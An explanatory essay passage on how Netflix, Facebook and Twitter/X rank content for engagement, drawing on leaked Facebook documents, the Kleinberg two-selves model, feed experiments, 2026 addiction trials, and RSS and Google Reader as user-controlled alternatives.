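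Engagement here means the chance that a member watches anything on a given day, so these are not losses in hours. The version of matrix factorisation was basic and untuned, which may exaggerate its disadvantage. On the other hand, members might trust a worse recommender less, which the model does not allow for. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. They treated engagement as a proxy for retention and declined to make precise claims about how much members benefit.

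### Does advertising explain the change?

By 2015, when all its revenue came from subscriptions, Netflix had already stopped treating recommendation as rating prediction and was building algorithms to increase viewing and retention. This makes it a strong counterexample to the broadest version of the case against advertising. *Big Recsys Redux* (2019), a Normcore Tech newsletter that contrasted Netflix with YouTube, made that case bluntly: "The real problem is YouTube's business model." The counterexample has to rest on the earlier evidence because Netflix added a tier with advertising in 2022, so the 2025 estimates come from a company that earned money from both subscriptions and advertising.

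Advertising may still make a difference. A service with advertisements can sell more of them when people watch longer, while one that charges a flat fee earns nothing from an extra hour of viewing unless it makes the member more likely to stay. A subscription company therefore has less reason to pursue hours for their own sake. The difference is smaller in practice, because Netflix's changes affected retention so little that the company relied on viewing hours to judge many of them.

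Gomez-Uribe and Hunt defended retention as a fair sign of value. They thought that because members could easily cancel at any time, maximising revenue through product changes was roughly the same as maximising what members got from the product. This argument has considerable merit. A misleading title may get a click, but it is unlikely to keep someone paying for six months, and a monthly fee gives members a regular reason to ask whether the service is worth it.

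People may also stay subscribed because they forget to cancel, because others in the household use the account, or because they watch every evening out of habit without much enjoying it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that only a low single-digit percentage of subscribers left each month, and that many of those losses came from failed payments. Few members were therefore deciding to leave, and a retention test gets most of its information from people who are close to that decision.

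Even if a member thinks carefully about whether to keep her subscription, her decision shows only whether she finds it worth the price. Suppose she pays $9 a month and gets $20 worth of enjoyment. If a new ranking reduced that enjoyment to $12 but led her to watch more, she would sensibly stay, and Netflix would count the change as an improvement in its tests.

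## How did Facebook's feed come to be ranked by predicted interactions?

Facebook's users pay nothing, so the company can't use subscription renewals to judge whether they think the service is worth having. It sells their attention to advertisers, and advertising brought in nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal documents. To learn what people value, Facebook has relied on surveys and on actions such as liking, commenting and sharing. It first ranked posts using a few settings that employees adjusted by hand. It now predicts many separate actions for each post and ranks posts by the sum of those predictions.

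### From knobs to predictions

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006 so that people could follow their friends' news without visiting each profile. Chris Cox, later Facebook's vice-president of product, recalled that ranking at first meant "turning knobs", for example to show a few more photos. He and a colleague made these adjustments in response to feedback, including angry emails, according to MarTech's 2013 article *EdgeRank Is Dead*.

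Businesses and clubs began publishing on Facebook in late 2007, and feeds became crowded. Engineers replaced the knobs with a formula called EdgeRank, and Facebook showed a simplified version of it in 2010:

score of an item = Σ over its edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)

An edge is an interaction with the item, such as a like, a photo tag or a comment (The Next Web, 2011). Affinity measures how close the viewer is to the person who interacted. The weight depends on the type of action, and the decay factor shrinks as the edge gets older.

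Suppose a close friend with an affinity of 0.9 commented on a photo yesterday, and the comment has a weight of 4 and a decay factor of 0.5. The comment adds 0.9 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.8 to the photo's score. An acquaintance with an affinity of 0.2 has just liked the photo, and the like has a weight and decay factor of 1, so it adds 0.2. The photo scores 2.0 and ranks above a newer post with three such likes, which scores 0.6.

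EdgeRank ranked stories by adding up things people had already done. In about 2011 Facebook replaced it with a machine-learning model, which by 2013 had as many as 100,000 weights. Lars Backstrom, who managed the engineers working on ranking, told MarTech that the model estimated how likely the viewer was to like or hide each story, and used both estimates to judge whether showing it would be a net positive. The model still used other people's likes and comments, but now to predict what the viewer would do.

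Facebook had good reason to rank posts somehow, since about 1,500 stories could appear each time a typical user visited. In a 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee wrote that use of the site dropped immediately wherever Facebook switched ranking off. The employee also saw a drawback, according to *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, in which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published the presentation. Because ranking hides the posts of friends who don't interest her, a user can add friends she hardly knows without having to see their posts, and then she has less reason to share anything personal with them. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

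### Adding up the predictions

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains the later system through an imaginary user, Juan. Facebook first collects the posts his friends, groups and followed pages have shared since he last logged in, plus some he missed earlier. A simple model cuts these from more than a thousand to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely he is to take each of several actions on each post, and the system combines these predictions into one score for each post. A final pass adds variety so he doesn't see several videos in a row.

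The score is a weighted sum. Social Media Today reproduced the formula from the engineers' account, and in simpler notation it is:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k

Each p is a prediction, such as the probability that Juan will comment, and each w is the weight of that action in the ranking. Juan is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but he is more likely to comment on the article, so which post he sees first depends on how much comments weigh relative to likes.

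Engineers can check a prediction against what Juan goes on to do, but they can't check a weight that way because it expresses a judgement about what matters. Lada and colleagues wrote that Facebook based this judgement on surveys asking people how meaningful an interaction was or whether a post had been worth their time. The formula also adapts to each person's habits. If Juan almost never comments, his predicted probability of commenting is close to zero, so it hardly affects his feed, whatever weight comments have.

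### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". People would see more from friends, family and groups, and less from businesses and the media. He said research had found that passively watching videos and reading articles was not as good for well-being as interacting with other people. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall, along with some measures of engagement. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's shares fell 4.5 per cent the day after the announcement.

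At the end of January 2018, Zuckerberg said that time spent on Facebook had already fallen by about 50 million hours a day, or 5 per cent. WGBH (2018) pointed out that this figure covered the last quarter of 2017, so it reflected earlier changes, including some to video recommendations, not the January one.

The company's documents became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had disclosed them to Congress and the American financial regulator. They included the points that Facebook gave to each kind of interaction in early 2018:

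| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

On this scale, a post expected to draw 100 likes and 2 significant comments scores 160. One expected to draw 20 likes, 10 reactions and 8 significant comments scores 310, despite having far fewer expected interactions.

Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a measure of whether the new ranking succeeded. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report on the same disclosures, Merrill and Oremus (2021) write that Facebook also used weights like these in the ranking itself. Suppose the feed multiplies each action's points by the chance that a user will take it, then adds the results. If she has a 40 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 4 per cent chance of reacting to it and a 1 per cent chance of commenting,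 the photo scores (0.4 × 1) + (0.04 × 5) + (0.01 × 30), or 0.9. If the chances for an argument about local politics are 8, 6 and 4 per cent, it scores (0.08 × 1) + (0.06 × 5) + (0.04 × 30), or 1.58. The feed places the argument above the photo, although she is five times as likely to like the photo.

Facebook had a little over a month to choose the weights. According to Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. The company also analysed experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people said they found meaningful and what would get them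 to post more.

To account for how close people were, Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was still worth 9 points, more than a friend's like or reaction. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so an insult could easily qualify. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed quite limited, because Facebook's note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

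### What researchers and political parties reported

By the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists had repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the change rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, listing things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, had received 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its news videos and articles about animals did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own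 data scientists cited his email when they warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, because a provocative article may attract both. But the researcher was worried about incentives, and a publisher that noticed the pattern could get more traffic by provoking people whether or not the comments caused the clicks.

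Political parties said they had done much the same. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on complaints from European parties that the change had made politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but used what worked. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

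These accounts come from the parties themselves, and blaming Facebook is a convenient excuse for a nasty campaign. But the parties were also admitting to something unattractive, which makes their accounts more believable. The outside figures are harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent in a 2019 report by the tracking company NewsWhip, but cautioned that the same material might have risen without help from the algorithm.

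Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", many of which were older than Facebook. That is true, but the researchers had claimed only that the new ranking rewarded angry posts. The company also repeated that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Backstrom, by then a vice-president, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation and that an "integrity team" worked to limit the damage.

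The scoring system made that team's job harder. The average post scored a few hundred, and Facebook could push a harmful one down by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Those posts would still come first even if Facebook halved their scores.

### The angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016, and one of them was an angry face. At first it gave all five the same weight, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like" and showed a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus traced the changes that followed:

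| Period | Like | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

People could use the angry face to object to a post, and Zuckerberg once encouraged them to use reactions to signal dislike. But an angry reaction raised the post's ranking, so someone who deliberately used it to signal dislike would have been shown more of what she disliked.

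The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the Washington Post's headline about "five points for anger" was misleading, since love also got five points and people used it far more often. Figures in a 2020 document support this objection. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at five points each, anger earned about 2 billion points and love 55 billion. But these totals don't show which posts benefited. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, so equal weights gave those posts an advantage.

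Employees proposed lower weights for the angry reaction in July 2019 and again later that year. Facebook dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because of reluctance to treat emotions differently. Before settling on a weight of zero, it considered 0.5 and asked its communications staff which figure would be easier to defend in public. After the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their overall activity stayed the same. This shows that Facebook could remove one harmful incentive without reducing activity. But there was only about one angry click for every 150 likes, so the result is weaker evidence of what would happen if Facebook reduced the weight on comments.

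### The return of public video

In April 2018 Facebook found that its new formula was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined the formula with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for meaningful social interactions "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the site, and thought that ranking public content was a better strategy. Metz found these details in an internal note from November 2019. The team's recommendation went against Zuckerberg's promise, made barely a year earlier, of less public content and less passive viewing.

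Facebook's main feed now mixes posts from accounts a person has chosen with recommended posts from accounts she hasn't, which gives her less control over what she sees. In a feed limited to friends and followed pages, the company could put posts in an order she disliked, but she had chosen whose posts could appear. With recommended posts, the company makes both choices.

### Well-being, posting and revenue

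Facebook said publicly that it made the 2018 change for users' well-being, and it gave employees the same reason. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

The documents also show that Facebook was worried about declining interaction. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and original posts had been falling for years. Employees feared that people might eventually stop using the site. They intended the new formula to reverse these declines, and it partly worked. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

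Reports conflict on how the formula affected the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. According to the November 2019 note described by Metz, the formula increased revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018. Both could be right, because time in the feed is only part of time on the platform and the measurements may cover different periods. If the note is right, Facebook gave up less than Zuckerberg had led people to expect.

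The evidence that revenue was the motive is less direct. Zuckerberg said that time spent interacting was more profitable than time spent passively watching, because people will put up with advertisements to see something they care about. He therefore expected the change to make money, but that doesn't establish that he made it for that reason. Neither CNN nor the Journal quotes anyone saying they chose a weight to sell more advertising. The change also doesn't fit the simplest theory about advertising, that a company selling attention will always try to maximise the time people spend on its service.

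A decision in 2020 shows more clearly what Facebook did when its aims conflicted. The feed gave a post extra credit if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. In early tests, reducing this credit for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other posts. In her account of a meeting with Zuckerberg, he was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, a measure Facebook had introduced as a way to improve people's well-being. By 2020, the company would extend a fix for a harmful side effect only if doing so didn't materially reduce MSI.

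### Meta's current account

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, describes its ranking in much more detail than it did in 2018. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta announced that it would list most of the types of data it uses to rank Facebook's feed, along with the predictions it makes from them. It withheld some details to avoid helping people evade its rules.

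According to the feed ranking page Meta had online in March 2026, the system has more than 100 prediction models. It scores posts from friends, groups and followed pages, inserts recommended posts and then adds advertisements. Meta groups the predictions by how useful it finds them. The most frequently used group includes whether a person will click, share, watch a video or interact in some other way, and whether she will want to see more or less from whoever shared the post. It also includes how many more comments a post will get if she comments on it or shares it, which resembles the credit Stepanov wanted to reduce.

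Meta still surveys people about whether posts were "worth your time" and trains a model to predict their answers. That prediction appears in the second group, below clicks and viewing time. The page doesn't give numerical weights, so outsiders can't work out how much a survey answer counts compared with a comment.

Meta lists several separate systems for Instagram. One ranks posts from accounts a person follows, another adds suggested posts to the same feed, and others serve Explore and Reels, which show posts and short videos from accounts the person may not follow. The overview, which covers Facebook and Instagram, says that the data help the models select what people are "most likely to engage with".

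Facebook users can influence their ranked feed by choosing favourites, unfollowing people and adjusting how strongly Meta pushes down low-quality posts. "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily change the score of a post and others like it. In 2023 Instagram added an "interested" button for Reels. None of the controls on Meta's page lets users set how much a comment counts in the ranking or rank their feed by predicted survey answers. They can avoid the scores by opening a separate Feeds tab, which shows the newest posts first alongside advertisements, but the Home tab remains ranked.

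## Does ranking for engagement give people what they want?

Meta predicts whether people will say a post is worth their time, but it relies more on its predictions about clicks and viewing. An assumption that economists call revealed preference could justify this. It holds that people's choices show what they value, so a platform that wants to know what its users like should look at what they do.

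There is a good case for ranking feeds by people's behaviour. Behavioural data takes no extra effort to provide and is far more plentiful than survey answers, some of which people give to make themselves look good. It also reflects what someone wants at the time, as when a Netflix member admires a documentary but would rather watch a comedy after work. And if a feed keeps disappointing people, they can stop using it, so the company loses users.

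This argument works only if people mostly do what they want to do.

### A user with two selves

A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or she may hope the host will move the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of a person with two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and knows when she has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her, and if it finds that item appealing, she goes on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene.

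Four numbers describe a visit. On average the reflective self gets a value v from each item until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more, and a probability p that the impulsive self carries her on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Then:

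expected items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit she wanted and the second covers the overrun. The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net value is negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants to see five items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses increasingly moreish content.

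| Moreishness (p) | Items she wanted | Overrun | Total viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Her viewing nearly triples while its value to her falls by 90%. A platform that raised p to get the longest possible visits would stop at 10/11, where she views 15 items and gains nothing. Any further increase would make her quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people announcing they are deleting their accounts, and these people are often among the heaviest users.

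Better content can also lengthen visits. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, she views 11 items instead of 6, and her net value rises from 9 to 19. Visits get longer in both cases, so the platform can't tell from their length which kind of change it has made.

The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, but it assumes that what they do shows what they want. Giving up advertising or letting someone else rank the feed would not correct that mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that reordered a feed for its user's benefit would have the same problem if it had data only on her past behaviour. One of Maes's agents could also have had this problem if it had learned only from its owner's behaviour.

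Engagement is a reasonable guide to what people want when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. The second condition matters because ranking by time spent favours a rambling video over a short one that answers the question, even for people who don't act on impulse.

The model assumes that people's reflective preferences are the ones that count. Some people would say that an evening of silly videos was exactly what they needed, even if they had planned something else. The model also doesn't show how moreish any real feed is, and finding out requires asking the people who read it.

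### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied this question with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

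The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
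| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, which is some support for revealed preference. But the difference was small, given that the algorithm predicts ten kinds of engagement and the alternative simply puts the newest tweets first. For political tweets, people wanted the algorithm's selection less than the chronological one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

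The ranked tweets left readers a little happier (0.12), but also angrier (0.27), sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12). The researchers had expected readers to be happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their algorithms for retention and that contented people come back.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and readers thought no better of their opponents.

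When readers wanted several tweets equally, putting the less hostile ones first, instead of ordering them at random, greatly reduced the attacks without showing people more of their own side. Those ties must therefore have included plenty of less hostile tweets. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the study couldn't test whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from opponents. Such tweets may have been scarce, since the engagement algorithm had picked half the pool.

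The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and reading twenty tweets for a survey is different from scrolling. A feed of followed accounts is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm had influenced whom people followed.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

If individual tweets in ranked feeds make people think worse of their political opponents, a few months without ranking might make them less hostile. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this during the 2020 American election by moving a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds with the newest posts first and studying them for three months.

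Time spent fell by about 21 per cent on Facebook and 11 per cent on Instagram. The new feeds were not clearly better for people. They contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, although on Facebook they also contained less abuse and more posts from moderate friends.

Political attitudes did not measurably change, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, while it had risen by about 1.1 in the United States between 1978 and 2020. Much of that rise came before social media, and from 1996 to 2012 it was steepest among the groups least likely to be online, which is separate evidence that feeds were not its main cause.

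The experiment could not measure all of ranking's effects, because it changed individual people's feeds and left everyone else's unchanged. If a Polish party writes harsher posts because Facebook's formula rewards them, its followers see those posts whether or not their own feeds are ranked.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found another gap in the 2020 result. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

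Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in 2020, but switching it on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and current affairs. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it on also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Affective polarisation, party loyalty and wellbeing did not change significantly in either direction.

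Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off comes from whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have kept appearing in a chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

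This explanation would account for the lack of an effect in 2020 even if Facebook's algorithm had influenced people earlier, since its users had followed accounts under a ranked feed for years. It is not certain, because people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not adjust for personality. The results also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and they cover only one platform in one summer.

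A shift in opinion isn't necessarily harmful, and nobody forced these users to follow anyone. But revealed preference is harder to apply when a feed changes whom people choose to follow, because a platform that later treats those choices as their preferences is partly measuring the effects of its own ranking.

One further experiment did change affective polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers gave X users a browser extension that used a language model to pick out political posts and reordered their "For You" feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed influenced how people felt about the two parties.

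The conflict with the other two field experiments is smaller than it looks. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out, as when Facebook users saw more politics but less abuse. The extension changed only the position of one kind of post and left the rest of the algorithm alone. That made it a better test than the other two of whether hostile posts affect people, though a worse one of what a platform's algorithm does overall. The immediate reactions that Milli and colleagues recorded could also occur without any lasting change, since a reader can be annoyed by a tweet and forget it by the evening.

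### Adding people's answers to the ranking

Platforms can rank for both engagement and stated preferences by adding predicted survey answers, such as Meta's, to the ranking score with a separate weight.

On Facebook's 2018 weights, the argument about local politics in the earlier example scored 1.58 and the holiday photo 0.9. Suppose the user is 20 per cent likely to say the argument was worth her time and 60 per cent likely to say so about the photo. If the survey prediction is added with a weight of 1, the argument still comes first, with 1.78 to the photo's 1.5. With a weight of 2, the photo comes first, with 2.1 to 1.98. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by what people find worthwhile, even if it gives their answers too little weight to change the order. If it chooses the weight by A/B testing for engagement, it is still ranking for engagement.

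Survey answers are scarce, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check how far engagement can be trusted. If changes that lengthen visits also lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed.

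Some behaviour says more than other behaviour about what people want. If visitors stay longer but fewer people visit each day, something may be wrong. Suggesting a break is also a kind of test, since readers who still want more will carry on and those who were merely hooked have a chance to leave. Milli and colleagues mention two methods that build such distinctions into the ranking. One counts passive engagement only as far as it agrees with what people say they want. The other learns from whether people come back, on the theory that returning is a more considered decision than continuing to scroll.

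The evidence is less clear on whether these signals help a platform keep its users. In the X experiment, 82 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed used the site at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. That suggests engagement ranking helps keep people using the site over seven weeks, but the comparison was with a feed that had no ranking. None of these experiments added survey answers to a live feed's ranking and then followed people to see who left.

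Retention has the same weakness here as at Netflix, because the user in the two-selves example keeps visiting while the net value she gets falls from 10 to 1.

### The trials over addictive design

American courts have begun to consider whether platforms harmed people by keeping them online too long. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman who said they had deliberately addicted her as a child. According to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026), the jury found that both companies designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the harm. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

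The jury added $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud (Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026)). This was a civil case, so the headline's "Guilty" is the wrong word. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Both companies had said they planned to appeal.

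The plaintiff blamed recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications for her body dysmorphia, depression and suicidal thoughts. The reported findings concern the design of the platforms as a whole, so we can't tell from them how much of the harm the jury attributed to ranking. Meta and YouTube denied that their services could be addictive and pointed to their parental controls and restrictions for teenagers. Google also argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

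Her case was the first of more than 1,500 similar ones to reach trial, and the claims in the others remain allegations. School districts and state attorneys general have brought hundreds more, and the first of these was due for trial later in 2026. A New Mexico jury found against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict, but that case concerned consumer protection law and the company's failure to protect children from sexual predators.

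A jury found serious harm and the experiment on X found no significant effect on wellbeing, but both could be right. Suppose a ranked feed lowers the wellbeing of one user in fifty by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else alone. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error on the X estimate for switching the algorithm on, which was roughly 0.07 either way. An experiment of that size can rule out a large average harm, but it would miss severe harm to a few people. We also can't infer from a verdict about one woman how many others are like her.

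Experiments in which people stop using social media come closer to measuring the total effect. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two in which people who stopped did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. This fits poorly with the view that people's use of these services shows how much they value them. But someone who leaves a platform loses her friends' posts and the notifications as well as the ranking, so these experiments can't show which of these was the problem.

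The difference in ages makes the evidence even harder to compare. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 on average, while the plaintiff in Los Angeles started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine.

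## What happened to feeds that readers chose for themselves?

Someone who leaves Facebook because she dislikes its ranking also loses her friends' posts, since one company supplies both. On the open Web, a format called RSS (Really Simple Syndication) let publishers supply the articles while each reader chose which sites to follow and which program to read them in. Most people never adopted RSS for reading news, but podcasts, which were built on it, became much more popular.

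### How RSS works

A site that offers RSS publishes a file, called a feed, that lists its latest items in a form software can read. The RSS Advisory Board's *RSS 2.0 Specification* (2006) requires a feed to give the site's title, address and description. Each item needs a title or a description and should also have a "guid", a string of characters that uniquely identifies it. To subscribe, a person gives the feed's address to a program called a feed reader.

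The program usually downloads the feed once an hour and compares the guids with those from earlier downloads. If a newspaper's feed lists 20 items and 17 of the guids match, the program shows the other three items as unread. The newspaper doesn't need the subscriber's name or email address.

Liu, Ramasubramanian and Sirer recorded this traffic for 45 days in Cornell University's computer science department, where 158 users followed 667 feeds (*Client Behavior and Feed Characteristics of RSS*, 2005). They also checked nearly 100,000 feeds every hour for three and a half days. More than half had changed by the first check, while a quarter did not change during that period. The average update altered 6.8 per cent of a feed, so most of each download repeated what the program already had. This was wasteful, but the design was simple and no company had to run a central service.

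A person's subscriptions are just a list of feed names and addresses, the closest thing RSS has to a profile. *OPML 2.0* specifies a file format for such lists, so people can export their subscriptions from one feed reader and import them into another. The table compares a feed reader on the user's own computer, Google's online feed reader and Facebook's main feed on the four tests of whom a system serves.

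| Test | Reader on user's computer | Google Reader | Facebook's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the profile? | The user | Google, but users could export their subscriptions | Facebook |
| Who sets the objective? | The user picks the sources, and the newest items usually come first | The user picked the sources, and Google supplied the sorting options | Facebook |
| Who pays? | The user, or nobody if the program is free | Google | Advertisers |
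| Who can inspect or replace it? | The user can see the whole list and change programs | Users could take their feeds elsewhere, but not their followers | Users can change some settings but can't install another ranking |

RSS gives its users more control than most agents of the 1990s did, but a basic feed reader doesn't learn which items matter to its user, as Maes's mail clerk did with messages. Liu and colleagues pointed out that in systems of this kind, the publisher defines each feed and subscribers can't select items within it. A subscriber who wants only a newspaper's science stories has to pick them out herself unless the newspaper offers a separate science feed.

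### Google Reader, 2005 to 2013

Google Reader began as a tool for checking that Google's blogging service handled feeds correctly. Its creator, Chris Wetherell, noticed that it was also a handy way to keep up with websites, according to Guay (2026), in *Google Reader was building the wrong future*. Google launched it in October 2005. It was free, and many early smartphone feed readers relied on it to fetch feeds. Users could also follow one another and share articles, which many of them remembered most fondly.

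Google Reader had just over 30 million users at its peak, according to The Verge's interviews with the original team, summarised in 9to5Google's *An interesting look back at why Google Reader was killed* (2023). To Google's executives, success meant hundreds of millions of users. A sign in the team's office counted the days since the last cancellation and always showed zero, according to a passage from The Verge quoted by 512 Pixels.

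Brian Shih, Google Reader's product manager until 2011, recalled that Google had threatened to take away the team in 2008, 2009 and 2010, each time to build a different social product, the last being its Facebook rival, Google+. In Shih (2013), *Ex-Google Reader PM on Why is Google killing Google Reader*, he called his explanation of the closure speculation because he had already left, but he was sure that running costs and revenue had nothing to do with it.

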